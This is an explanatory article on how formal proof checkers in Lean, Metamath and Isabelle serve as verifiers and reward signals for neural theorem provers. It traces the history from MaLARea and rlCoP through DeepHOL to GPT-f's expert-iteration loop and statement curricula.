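# Formal proof checkers as verifiers and reward signals in neural theorem proving

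## What does a proof checker do, and how can a learning system use it?

A proof checker is a program that decides whether a formal proof is valid. A formal proof spells out every statement and step in an exact language with fixed rules, so a computer can check it without understanding the mathematics. The checker is part of a proof assistant, a larger program in which people write definitions, state theorems and build proofs. The best-known neural provers have mostly used the proof assistants Metamath, Isabelle and Lean. Norman Megill developed Metamath in 1990, Isabelle grew out of work at Cambridge in the 1980s, and Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013.

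Neural theorem proving uses neural networks to search for formal proofs. OpenAI's GPT-f did this in 2020 with a language model, a network that learns to continue text. Later systems include Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Prover and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the Lean project's tutorial, distinguishes between using a computer to help find a proof and using it to verify a proof that someone offers. In all four systems, a network searches for proofs and a checker verifies them.

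### A very short theorem in Lean

Suppose that two things, P and Q, both hold. Then Q and P both hold. In Lean the theorem and a proof of it look like this:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the formal statement. P and Q stand for any two propositions, h is the assumption "P and Q", and the conclusion "Q and P" comes after the last colon. At this point Lean has one goal (a statement still to be proved), which is Q ∧ P, given h.

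Everything after `by` is a list of tactics, which are commands that close a goal or replace it with subgoals. The tactic `apply And.intro` uses the rule that proving two statements separately proves their conjunction, so it replaces the goal with two smaller ones, Q and P. The tactic `exact h.right` closes Q with the second half of the assumption, and `exact h.left` closes P with the first half. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

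The tactics are not quite the proof itself. Lean's tutorial describes them as instructions for building a proof term, the object that encodes the whole argument. Here the proof term is short:

```lean
fun P Q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, that in the logic behind Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking types, much as a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a word. For example, to prove Q ∧ P from an assumption h of type P ∧ Q, one can apply `And.intro` to `h.right`, which has type Q, and `h.left`, which has type P. The result has type Q ∧ P, as the statement requires, so the check succeeds. In the opposite order, the result would have type P ∧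 Q and the check would fail, even if the mistake looks harmless to a reader.

Lean's kernel does this last check. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proof terms, and every tactic must produce a term for it to check, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. *What is the kernel?*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker for Lean, concludes that anyone who trusts the kernel can ignore errors made during the proof search. Isabelle gets the same protection in a different way. In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) describe a kernel that alone can create theorems, a restriction enforced by the type system of the surrounding programming language. Isabelle does not even need to store the proof afterwards.

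This design predates language models but suits them well. A network that writes tactics can make any number of mistakes without making the kernel less reliable, because the kernel checks its output as it would any other untrusted suggestion. The kernel itself must still be trusted, but it is small enough for outsiders to rebuild. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker for Lean, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Problems can still come from the software around the kernel, or from a formal statement that does not mean what its author intended. Lean's manual distinguishes the meaning of a statement from the validity of its proof.

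### How Metamath, Isabelle and Lean differ for a model

A model that proves theorems writes down steps, and the three systems differ mainly in how large a step is.

Metamath has a very small proof checker. Its only operation is substitution: it replaces the variables in an axiom or an earlier theorem with expressions and checks whether the result matches what is being proved. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020), the GPT-f paper, gives the example of proving 3 + 2 = 5. One can apply the theorem that if A = B and B = C then A = C, with 3 + 2 for A and 5 for C. Nothing in the goal determines B. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1, which leaves two subgoals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, the second of which is the definition of 5. A model has to come up with the 4 + 1, after which the checker can confirm mechanically that the symbols match.

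A checker for such a language can be tiny. According to Metamath's home page, one checker is 300 lines of Python, and five independent programs routinely check the main library. Metamath proofs are long, however. According to the Metamath Proof Explorer, the online edition of that library, the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 takes 26,323 steps when traced back to the axioms. A new proof can cite earlier theorems instead of repeating their steps, but Polu and Sutskever still estimate that a Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times the size of the informal text, compared with 1 to 3 times in Lean. A longer proof gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Polu and Sutskever chose Metamath anyway, partly because a goal and the list of available theorems describe the situation completely. In systems with richer languages, the meaning of a line can depend on definitions and settings far away in the file, which the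 model's input must then include.

In Isabelle and Lean, one tactic can replace hundreds of Metamath steps. Some tactics simplify expressions or prove linear inequalities automatically. Isabelle also has Sledgehammer, which passes the current goal and hundreds of possibly relevant facts to outside automated provers. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer uses the facts from its proof to rebuild the argument inside Isabelle's kernel, so the result doesn't depend on the outside prover being correct.

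Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, measured how much Sledgehammer can help a language model. Their model was poor at picking facts out of the library. Only 1.9 percent of the steps it wrote that had to name such facts advanced the proof, compared with 28.2 percent of its other steps. So they trained it to output a special marker wherever Sledgehammer could take over. On 3,000 test theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, Isabelle's large public collection, the model alone proved 39.0 percent and Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7 percent. Together, the two separate provers covered 48.8 percent of the theorems, but the combined system proved 57.0 percent because each could finish what the other had begun. The model had only 700 million parameters, so a larger one might do better than 1.9 percent on steps that name facts.

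Models use libraries as training examples and as a source of facts to cite. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions. Slides hosted by EuroProofNet, a European research network on proof systems, put the Archive of Formal Proofs at about 300,000 lemmas. Metamath's main library has about 41,000 proofs. Although these libraries are very large for formal mathematics, they are small for machine learning, which is one reason the builders of provers wanted models to produce their own training data.

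### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

A program can check a proof by going through it once, but to find one it has to choose among many possible next steps at every point. With 32 candidate tactics for each goal, a ten-step proof is one of 32^10, or about 10^15, possible paths. The Metamath Proof Explorer explains that its contributors chose substitutions by making intelligent guesses and then verifying that they worked.

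Finding a proof takes far more computing time than checking one. Polu and Sutskever needed around 1,000 hours of graphics-processor time to run one of their larger models on a validation set of about 1,000 theorems. That is about an hour per theorem, and many of the searches failed. Carneiro (2019) reported in *Metamath Zero* that Metamath's standard program checks the entire library in about eight seconds, and that the fastest checker then available had done it in 0.7 seconds. Lean's proofs take longer to check. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that times different checkers on the same files, lists 33.7 minutes for the official kernel to check all of Mathlib and 63 seconds for the fastest program. The official kernel's time works out to about a hundredth of a second per theorem.

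The time needed to check a finished proof term doesn't include running the tactics that build it, which a learning system also has to do. A powerful tactic may do a lot of searching itself. Jiang and colleagues allowed ten seconds for an ordinary step and thirty for a call to Sledgehammer. Checking a model's work in Lean or Isabelle takes much less computation than finding a proof, but the total is considerable over millions of attempts.

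A proof checker also needs no human label for each proof, whereas training a network to recognise cats requires someone to mark which pictures contain cats. The checker works out its verdict from the statement and the proof alone, so it can judge a new proof of a theorem that no one has proved before. Mathematics in ordinary language has no check this convenient. Hubert and colleagues note that the usual substitutes are to compare final answers with known solutions, or to compare the reasoning with a reference proof using systems that are not fully trustworthy. Comparing final answers requires an answer key and can miss bad reasoning that leads to a right answer.

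People still have to supply the formal statements or a system that translates them from ordinary mathematical text, a process called autoformalization. A rejection carries much less information than an acceptance because it shows only that this proof fails. The theorem may be false, or it may be true and the model may be far from finding a proof.

### Three uses of a checker

The simplest use of a proof checker is to filter a model's output. The model writes complete proofs, the checker accepts or rejects each one, and the user sees only those it accepts. A prover that is right once in a hundred attempts is then useful, because the user doesn't have to read the ninety-nine failed proofs.

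A checker can also report the result of each step during a search. After every tactic, the proof assistant returns either an error or the remaining goals, which the search program uses to choose its next step. (Strictly, the whole proof assistant does this work; the kernel checks the finished term.) Hubert and colleagues borrow terms from game-playing programs, calling the current set of goals and assumptions the position and a tactic a move. Two learned components usually guide such a search. The policy is the model, or the part of it, that proposes the next tactic or a whole proof. The value function estimates how likely a goal is to be proved, or how long its proof will be, so that the search can focus on promising branches. GPT-f, for instance, sampled 32 tactics for a goal, discarded those that broke Metamath's rules and put the subgoals of the rest in a queue.

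Neither of these uses requires changing the model. The third use trains the model, with the checker's verdict as the reward. One way to do this is expert iteration, in which the model repeatedly searches for proofs, keeps those that pass the check and trains on them. The other is reinforcement learning, the general name for training that makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely.

The two are closer than their names suggest. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy produces the proof y when it is given the statement x, and let the reward r be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it does not. The simplest form of reinforcement learning lets the policy make many attempts and then moves the network's weights in the direction

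r · ∇ log π(y | x),

averaged over the attempts, where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. A failed attempt has r = 0 and drops out. For a successful one, the step is exactly the step that ordinary training on y would take. With a pass-or-fail reward, then, this kind of reinforcement learning amounts to training on one's own accepted proofs. In practice the methods do diverge. Expert iteration tends to collect a large batch of proofs, often with the help of a search, before it trains on any of them. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each attempt with the average result, so that failures actively push a proof's probability down.

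Neither method gets a training signal from a problem that the model never solves. If every attempt fails, the pass-or-fail reward is always zero and gives no basis for preferring one attempt over another. Much of the ingenuity in neural provers has gone into making some attempts succeed, through better search, easier problems or a more informative signal than pass or fail.

### How researchers measure provers

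The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 63 percent when p is 1 percent and k is 100. A proof checker automatically finds any correct proof among the hundred attempts. In many other fields a person would have to find the correct answer, so pass@k would make a system look more useful than it is.

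What counts as an attempt varies widely between systems, so a score means little without knowing how much computation was allowed. For GPT-f, one attempt was a search that could expand up to 128 goals and sample 32 tactics for each, or 4,096 tactics in all. Its final evaluation allowed 32 attempts per theorem, with longer searches. For a model that writes whole proofs, an attempt is a single text. Hubert and colleagues instead report computing time per problem, which ranges from two minutes on one of Google's TPU chips to 500 days of TPU time.

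Researchers often test provers on three benchmarks. miniF2F consists of 488 problems, mostly from school mathematics competitions, split evenly between validation and testing. It has versions in Lean, Metamath and Isabelle, so researchers can compare provers across systems. AlphaProof solved 99.6 percent of a corrected version of the test half with its largest compute budget, so miniF2F leaves little room to measure further improvement. ProofNet takes its statements from undergraduate textbooks, and PutnamBench uses problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard annual contest for undergraduates in North America.

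### A question of origins

Verifier-driven training uses a check on a model's outputs to decide which of them the model learns from or earns a reward for. It is no longer confined to theorem proving. Language models now learn to solve mathematical and programming problems in much the same way, and this has made them far more capable. The method's origin is somewhat disputed because of an argument about research on AI safety.

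Scalable oversight is research on how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. A related line of research trains models from feedback, most often by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model to give answers like the preferred one. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work on both. Some critics say this work made models more capable and so hastened the systems the researchers were worried about.

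Neural provers are a good test case for that charge, because their builders wanted to do mathematics. Polu and Sutskever gave three reasons for choosing theorem proving: it probably requires general reasoning, proofs are quick to check, and a checker lets a system generate its own training data. They compared it to Go, where programs had already learned from automatic verdicts on their own play. They did not list supervising AI as a reason. Did later reasoning models take their training method from provers like this one, did both inherit it from game-playing programs, or did research on oversight and feedback contribute something neither could have supplied?

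## Did provers learn from checked proofs before language models?

A system called MaLARea (Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning) was learning from checked proofs in 2007, thirteen years before GPT-f. Its creator, Josef Urban, described the first version in a workshop volume that year (CEUR Workshop Proceedings, 2007). MaLARea tried to prove a collection of theorems, learned from the proofs it found, and then retried the theorems it had failed to prove. It contained no neural network.

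Many later learning provers had no such loop. They were trained on human-written proofs and used the formal system to check steps during a search, but not to produce new training data.

### Learning which facts to use

MaLARea used two automated theorem provers, E and SPASS, to search for proofs. These programs apply fixed logical rules without human guidance. Their searches easily become unmanageable in a large library, because each fact can combine with many others. Urban tested MaLARea on 252 theorems from the library of the proof assistant Mizar, with an average of about 400 formulas per problem.

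Whenever a prover succeeded, MaLARea recorded the symbols in the theorem and the facts used in its proof. From these records, a simple statistical classifier learned which facts went with which symbols, and it used this to rank the facts for each new theorem. For example, if proofs about continuous functions repeatedly used a certain lemma on limits, that lemma would rank higher for the next theorem that mentioned continuity.

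After two initial passes over the problems, MaLARea gave the provers only the top-ranked facts, sometimes as few as four, and one second per theorem. If they found nothing new, it doubled the number of facts, up to 128, and after that it quadrupled the time limit. As soon as they found a proof, it retrained the classifier and returned to the smallest limits, in case the new proof had made another theorem easy. In one run, the provers needed 128 facts and a four-second limit for one theorem, and then solved three more within the one-second limit.

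The best run proved 142 of the 252 theorems in the 21 hours the rules allowed. With the same total time, E alone proved 89 and SPASS alone proved 81, and the two proved 104 between them. Part of the gain did not come from learning. The run proved 96 theorems in its first pass, when every fact was available, and the second pass chose facts only by the symbols they shared with the theorem.

Failed attempts could be useful too. When a prover established that a theorem did not follow from the chosen facts, MaLARea skipped any smaller selection of them. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field*, a 2012 overview, explains that such runs can also yield countermodels, structures where the facts hold and the theorem does not. Later versions of MaLARea used these to assess which facts were relevant.

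Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil (2014) report in *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* that the loop originally started with no stored proofs. For a 2012 competition, they gave it 13,455 proofs of training problems in advance. A rewritten version won a 2013 competition by solving 239 of 750 problems, while the runner-up solved 135. The rules no longer let a system return to an unsolved problem, so this win is better evidence for learning from proofs than for the loop.

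MaLARea already fits the broad definition of verifier-driven training, but its check was unusual. Its classifier produced a list of facts, and the check was whether E or SPASS could complete a proof from them. A good list could fail because the provers ran out of time. The classifier also had no influence on the search inside the provers.

### Expert iteration began with a board game

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The expert is a slow tree search that plays out many continuations before choosing a move, and the apprentice is a neural network that proposes a move immediately. In each round, the apprentice plays games to generate positions, the expert chooses moves for those positions, and the apprentice trains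 to imitate the expert. The improved apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger.

In expert iteration, the apprentice network learns from lost games as well as won ones. If the search visits a position s a total of n(s) times and tries move a on n(s, a) of those visits, the network learns to give that move a probability of n(s, a)/n(s). Wins and losses affect this probability because the search spends more visits on moves that lead to wins. Work on theorem proving often uses the term "expert iteration" more loosely, for any repeated training on successful attempts.

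The resulting program was given no knowledge of Hex beyond its rules, and it won 75.3 percent of its games against the champion program MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used essentially the same method for Go, with about 100,000 times as much computation in training, and AlphaZero extended it to chess and shogi. Anthony and colleagues say the two groups developed the method independently. The first version of their paper came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was published.

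### Guiding every step of a search

In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues credit MaLARea with the earlier loops of proving and learning, and name the new game-playing programs, including the one for Hex, as an inspiration.

The prover rlCoP works by contradiction. It assumes that the theorem is false and builds a tree of consequences, and the proof is complete when every branch contains a contradiction. rlCoP is based on a version of leanCoP, a prover whose core fits in seven lines of code. Removing leanCoP's rule of trying short proofs before long ones left a program that chose its steps at random.

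A tree search then replaced the random choice. At each point it takes the step i with the highest value of

w_i / n_i + c · p_i · √(ln N / n_i),

where n_i is the number of times the search has tried the step, w_i is the total reward from those tries, N is the number of visits to the current position and c is 2. The first term favours steps that have gone well so far. The second favours steps that the search has seldom tried, in proportion to p_i, the probability that the policy gives them.

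Suppose that N is 100 and the policy gives steps A and B the same probability, 0.3. A has an average reward of 0.5 after 80 tries, so it scores 0.64. B has a lower average, 0.4, but has been tried only 5 times, so it scores 0.98 and the search tries it next. If the policy had given B a probability of 0.05, B would have scored 0.50 and the search would have tried A instead.

The rules of logic determine which steps are legal and whether the tree is complete. Training used no human proofs. After each round, the value function learned to predict 1 for positions that led to a finished proof, or slightly less if the proof was still many steps from completion, and 0 for positions from failed attempts. The policy learned to predict how often the search had chosen each step. Both used decision trees because neural networks ran more slowly and had done little better in brief trials.

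The problems were 32,524 theorems from the Mizar library, with a tenth held back for testing. With 200,000 steps per problem, the random prover solved 431 of the 3,252 test problems, and the ordinary prover, with its hand-designed search order, solved 1,143. rlCoP solved 804 before any learning, 1,354 after one round, and 1,624 in the fifth round, its best, 42 percent more than the ordinary prover.

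The learned guidance made rlCoP about four times slower per step, so it took more time than the ordinary prover for the same number of steps. Even with more time, the ordinary prover would probably have solved fewer problems. With twenty times as many steps, it solved 13,952 problems in the full collection, compared with 16,027 for rlCoP, although rlCoP had practised on most of them. Leading automated provers had already solved every problem in the collection, using many strategies and long time limits, whereas rlCoP solved half of the test problems.

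Progress also stopped early. From the fourth round to the tenth, the number of training problems solved stayed between 14,342 and 14,498, a little under half. A fixed list of theorems does not adjust to the prover's strength, as the opponent does when a program plays a game against itself.

### Provers that learned only from people

Two years before rlCoP, *Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) combined tree search with neural networks, but trained the networks on human proofs from Metamath's library. One network chose a theorem to apply, another generated the expressions to substitute into it, and a third estimated whether a goal was provable. Metamath's rules determined which steps were legal and when a proof was complete, but Holophrasm did not train on the proofs it found.

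Holophrasm proved 388 of 2,720 test theorems, or 14.3 percent. Whalen gave no baseline for the same theorems. The best systems of the time proved about 40 percent of the Mizar library, but that is a different collection in a different language.

Whalen needed unprovable goals to train the network that judged goals, but human proofs contain few examples of bad steps. Whalen therefore used goals that the other two networks had suggested and that did not appear in the human proofs. Some of these may have been provable, since Holophrasm did not try to prove them before labelling them as unprovable.

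*TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2018) got much further with human proofs, in the proof assistant HOL4. For each goal, it looks up similar goals in existing proofs and tries the tactics that worked there. Goals are considered similar if they share features such as symbols and subexpressions, with rare features weighted far more heavily than common ones. HOL4 runs each tactic, and a tree search determines where to continue.

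With 60 seconds per theorem, TacticToe proved 66.4 percent of the 7,164 theorems in HOL4's standard library, while E proved 34.5 percent. Gauthier and colleagues had considered neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, as in AlphaGo Zero, but decided against them because the training took a lot of computation and nobody had yet shown that it worked for such problems. A month later, Kaliszyk and Urban, who also worked on TacticToe, released rlCoP, which used decision trees instead of neural networks.

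Provers that learn from human proofs are limited by how few of them are available. Wang and Deng (2020) point out in *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* that a computer science graduate student can need months to master a formal language, and then days to formalise one page of a textbook.

### What a prover's own proofs add

Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) built HOList, a software environment based on the proof assistant HOL Light, and a neural prover within it called DeepHOL. They compared training DeepHOL on human proofs with training it on a mixture of human proofs and its own.

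DeepHOL's network ranks 41 tactics for each goal and ranks existing theorems as arguments for those tactics. In each round of the training loop, the system attempted 2,000 theorems drawn at random from a training set of 10,199, and the network trained on steps from both its successful proofs and human proofs. Bansal and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but it is closer to expert iteration in the looser sense.

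The system used HOL Light to generate training examples as well as to check proofs. A successful step often cited theorems it did not need, so the system removed the cited theorems one at a time and reran the step. If the outcome stayed the same, the removed theorem became a training example of what not to cite. The search ran outside HOL Light, so the team also wrote a program that translated finished proofs back into HOL Light's own programming language, where they had to pass HOL Light's kernel of about 400 lines.

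HOL Light's built-in automatic prover proved 6.1 percent of 3,225 theorems kept out of training. The best network trained only on human proofs proved 32.65 percent, and the best network from the loop proved 38.9 percent. That loop also used a new way of choosing arguments that took the tactic into account. Without that change, the loop reached 36.3 percent, so training on the prover's own proofs probably accounts for about four points of the gain. The networks in the loop were smaller than the best one trained on human proofs, which if anything put the loop at a disadvantage.

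Human proofs still mattered, because a loop that started without them produced a weaker prover in preliminary experiments. A follow-up, *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019), removed much of that dependence. Its prover did better than a network trained only on human proofs and came close to a system that combined human proofs with such a loop.

### Writing expressions that no one supplied

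Apart from Holophrasm, these systems mostly worked with existing material. MaLARea selected known facts, and rlCoP could fill in variables only by matching formulas from the problem. TacticToe reused tactics from human proofs. DeepHOL did not support tactics that take a mathematical expression as an argument.

Many proofs depend on an expression that doesn't appear in the theorem's statement. For example, the usual proof that there is a prime larger than n considers a prime factor of n! + 1, and a program that only ranks existing theorems cannot produce n! + 1. Polu and Sutskever identified the inability to generate original mathematical terms as a major limitation of automated provers, and they hoped a language model could overcome it.

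Holophrasm's second network could already fill gaps like the 4 + 1 in Metamath's proof that 3 + 2 = 5. When allowed five suggestions, it produced an entirely correct one for 51.3 percent of the test steps. But the network was small, was trained only on Metamath, and did not learn from the proofs it helped to find. GPT-f used a much larger model that could write such expressions and was also trained on its own proof searches.

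## How did GPT-f train on proofs it had found itself?

GPT-f's language model writes a Metamath proof one step at a time, as text. Polu and Sutskever first trained it on web pages, then on a mixture of computer code, mathematics papers and posts from a mathematics forum, and finally on human proofs from Metamath's library, which contains about three million steps from 38,000 theorems. They set aside about 1,000 theorems for validation and another 1,000 for a final test. Their main model, which they call the 700m model, had 774 million parameters.

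### From a goal to a queue of subgoals

Each training example pairs a goal with the step a person took from it. After training, a search program gives the model a goal and the model writes a step. For example, the step for the goal 3 + 2 = 5 has to include the intermediate term 4 + 1, which the goal does not determine.

The model writes out the statement of the theorem to apply, not its name. The program then looks the statement up in a table of the library's theorems, as Polu explained in *GPT-f paper* (2020), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server. Writing statements made learning much easier, probably because theorems and substitutions then look alike.

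The program samples its 32 steps and removes duplicates. The Metamath checker then rejects any step whose expressions break Metamath's grammar, whose result does not match the goal, or whose theorem is not in the library. It also rejects theorems that come later in the library than the one being proved, since their proofs might depend on it. Polu estimated that dropping this last rule would raise the success rate by two or three points.

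The program adds the subgoals of the remaining steps to the queue and keeps expanding the first goal in it until it has a complete proof or reaches its limit of 128 goals. It can export a finished proof to Metamath's own format, so an independent checker can verify it too.

In the first version of the search, the order of the queue depended only on how probable the model's steps were. Suppose a goal lies L steps below the theorem and the model gave those steps the probabilities p_1, ..., p_L. Its score is

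log p_1 + log p_2 + ... + log p_L,

and the goal with the highest score goes first. Each logarithm is negative or zero, so a score can only fall as the search goes deeper. A goal two steps down, with a probability of 0.5 for each step, scores −1.39. A goal six steps down scores −2.14 even if the model gave every step 0.7, so it has to wait. The search therefore tends to spread out near the top of the tree, which is a problem for theorems with long proofs. *BFS-Prover* (2025), a later system for Lean, divides the sum by L^α, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the two scores become −0.69 and −0.36, and the deeper goal goes first.

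### Learning which goals can be proved

Polu and Sutskever replaced this ordering with a learned value function. The program labels each goal visited in a search "proved" if the search proved it, even if the final proof does not use it, and "not proved" otherwise. The same language model learns to predict the label from the goal, and the probability it gives to "proved" is the estimate f(g) for a goal g.

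A tactic is only useful if every subgoal it leaves can be proved. The value of a goal is therefore the product of the estimates for all the subgoals that the same tactic produced:

V(g) = f(g_1) · f(g_2) · ... · f(g_k),

where g is one of g_1, ..., g_k. If a tactic leaves two subgoals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, both get the value 0.54. Another tactic that leaves a single subgoal with an estimate of 0.7 takes priority over both. If the chances were independent, 0.54 would be the probability that both subgoals are provable.

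The product leaves out the rest of the proof, so a goal deep in the tree can have a high value even if the proof also depends on a hopeless subgoal higher up. The labels are also imperfect, because "not proved" may only mean that the search ran out of time or explored other goals instead. They are still better than Holophrasm's labels, which were assigned without attempting a proof.

In each round, the current model searched for proofs of the theorems in the training set. The program added the steps of any proofs it found to the human ones and labeled the goals that the searches visited. If a goal had both labels, "proved" took precedence. Polu and Sutskever then retrained the model on writing steps and predicting labels together, and used it for the next round of searches.

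The researchers had to avoid training GPT-f for too long on the same theorems. An overtrained model gave very high probabilities to steps it had memorised, so its searches explored less and produced poorer data for the next round.

### What two rounds of retraining added

Polu and Sutskever also ran a version that trained on the new proofs but had no value function, to separate the effect of the value function from that of the extra proofs. The scores are percentages of the validation theorems proved within four attempts.

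| Model and training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160m, found proofs only | 34.79 | 38.17 | 38.34 |
| 160m, found proofs and value function | 34.79 | 39.27 | 40.70 |
| 700m, found proofs only | 42.56 | 42.23 | 43.15 |
| 700m, found proofs and value function | 42.56 | 44.59 | 47.21 |

For the 700m model, two rounds of training only on proofs it had found added 0.6 points, or about six theorems out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. With the value function, the gain was 4.65 points. Both versions presumably trained on the same new proofs in the first round, because there was no value function yet to guide the search for them. If so, the 2.4-point gap after that round was due to the value function itself. The gap grew to 4.1 points by the second round, perhaps because the better search had also found better training data.

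The new proofs helped so little partly because every theorem in the training set came from Metamath's library and already had a human proof, which the model had trained on. A newly found proof was at most a second proof of the same theorem. (The smaller model did gain 3.4 points from such proofs in the first round, but almost nothing in the second.) Failed search branches, however, provide many examples of dead ends, which human proofs lack. GPT-f's own searches were more useful for teaching it which goals to pursue than for teaching it new steps.

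Each round took about 20,000 hours on V100 graphics processors. Polu said that nearly all of this time went into searching for proofs, and only 500 to 1,000 hours into training the model. Jason Rute, a researcher who later helped to bring GPT-f to Lean, put the cost at about $20,000 per round and noted that GPT-f had been through only two rounds, whereas DeepHOL's much cheaper network had been through thousands. Christian Szegedy, one of DeepHOL's creators, said in the same discussion that his team had tried a similar language model earlier that year. It performed about as well as their existing system, but cost so much more to run that they turned to other uses for it.

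For the final test, Polu and Sutskever allowed 32 attempts per theorem and up to 256 expanded goals per attempt. GPT-f proved 56.22 percent of the test theorems, against 21.16 percent for the previous best Metamath prover, Wang and Deng's MetaGen-IL. The training loop accounted for only 4.65 points of the improvement on the validation set, where GPT-f's final score was 56.50 percent. Pre-training on web pages and mathematics added 11 points, extra search at test time added 9.3, the change to a Transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) added 7.8, and a larger model added 2.6.

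Making more attempts at each proof helped GPT-f much more than searching longer in each attempt. With four attempts, doubling the search limit from 128 to 256 goals raised the validation score from 47.21 to 47.29 percent. Increasing the number of attempts from four to 32 then raised it to 56.50 percent.

### Twenty-three shorter proofs

The searches sometimes found a shorter proof than the one in the library, and Metamath's contributors value short proofs. In March 2020, six months before the paper came out, Polu (2020) offered a first batch of these proofs to their mailing list in *Deep Learning powered proof shortening*. The model had found them for theorems in the test set, given only their statements. In all, 23 shortened proofs from GPT-f were accepted into the library, after the team confirmed that none of them relied on additional axioms.

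Alexander van der Vekens compared four of his original proofs with GPT-f's versions. GPT-f had cut one from 33 main steps to 16 and another from 12 to 7. In each case, most of the saving came from a single library theorem he had not used. He had written these proofs in his first year with Metamath, so they were not the hardest to improve, though the community had recently run its own automatic shortening program over the whole library. Another contributor soon shortened one of GPT-f's proofs by hand from 67 bytes to 45.

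Polu and Sutskever believed that this was the first time a deep learning system had contributed proofs to a formal library. When a reader objected that computers had been producing formal proofs for decades, Polu replied that the claim covered only deep learning, and conceded that the distinction was rather arbitrary (*GPT-f paper*, a 2020 thread on the Metamath list).

When a contributor asked for shorter proofs of two geometry theorems, GPT-f searched for a weekend and found no proof of either. According to Polu, one of the proofs was too long for GPT-f to find. The other depended on a lemma that the library rarely uses elsewhere, and unless the search produced the lemma's exact statement, it would in effect have had to prove the lemma from scratch.

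### From Metamath to Lean

Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, moved GPT-f to Lean. They had few human proofs to train on, so they made more use of each one by turning Lean's proof terms into nine kinds of exercise, such as filling in a missing part or predicting which theorem comes next. The exercises raised the share of held-out Mathlib theorems that the model could prove from 32 to 48 percent, without training it on proofs it had found itself. They also warned that a model looping over a fixed list of theorems would eventually have nothing left to learn from.

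Lean's tactics made a large difference on competition problems. In *MiniF2F*, Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) ran GPT-f in Metamath and Lean with models of the same size and the same search budget. With eight attempts per problem, it solved 1.6 percent of miniF2F's test half in Metamath and 29.2 percent in Lean. Its proofs averaged 20 steps in Metamath and 2.5 tactics in Lean.

For example, one problem says that a² + b² = 2 and asks for a proof that ab ≤ 1. The Lean model solved it in one line:

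```lean
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` tries to derive an inequality by combining others. It cannot prove this one without help, so the model supplied three hints in the brackets. The last hint is that (a − b)² is never negative. Expanding this gives 2ab ≤ a² + b², and since a² + b² is 2, ab is at most 1. In Metamath the same argument takes many small rearrangements, and GPT-f did not find it.

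Some of Lean's advantage was independent of the language model. A search through a fixed list of tactics, with no learning, solved 18.0 percent of the test problems, while GPT-f solved 24.6 percent with one attempt at each.

### A curriculum of statements without proofs

rlCoP's progress had stalled on a fixed list of theorems. If the next theorem is far too hard, nothing in such a list need lead up to it. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, proposed to fill the gap with formal statements of many levels of difficulty, for which nobody had to write a proof. This is much cheaper than collecting proofs. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a trained person needs about 15 minutes to write a formal statement of a competition problem, and half as long again goes into reviewing it.

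The system attempted every statement in every round. It proved the easy ones first, trained on those proofs, and could then prove some that it had failed to prove before. This created a curriculum from easy to hard, although nobody had arranged the statements in that order or labelled the easy ones.

The model was the same size as GPT-f's main model. In each search it could expand 512 goals and try eight tactics on each, for the same total of 4,096 as before. After every round, Polu and colleagues went back to a base model trained on human proofs and retrained it on those proofs and everything the searches had found so far.

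They also changed the value function to estimate how long a proof would be, instead of only whether one existed. The model learned to put each goal into one of eleven classes, numbered 0 to 10. Class 0 is for goals that the search did not prove, class 1 is for proofs of more than 20 tactics, and classes 2 to 10 are for progressively shorter proofs. The value is the average class number under the model's probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model is certain that one goal has a fairly long proof, in class 3, that goal's value is 0.3. If it gives another goal equal chances of having a very short proof, in class 10, and no proof, the value is 0.5, so the search tries the second goal first.

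In this version, a "goal" contained everything that remained to be proved on a branch. The search therefore didn't have to multiply estimates for separate subgoals, and its estimates no longer left out hopeless subgoals elsewhere in the same proof.

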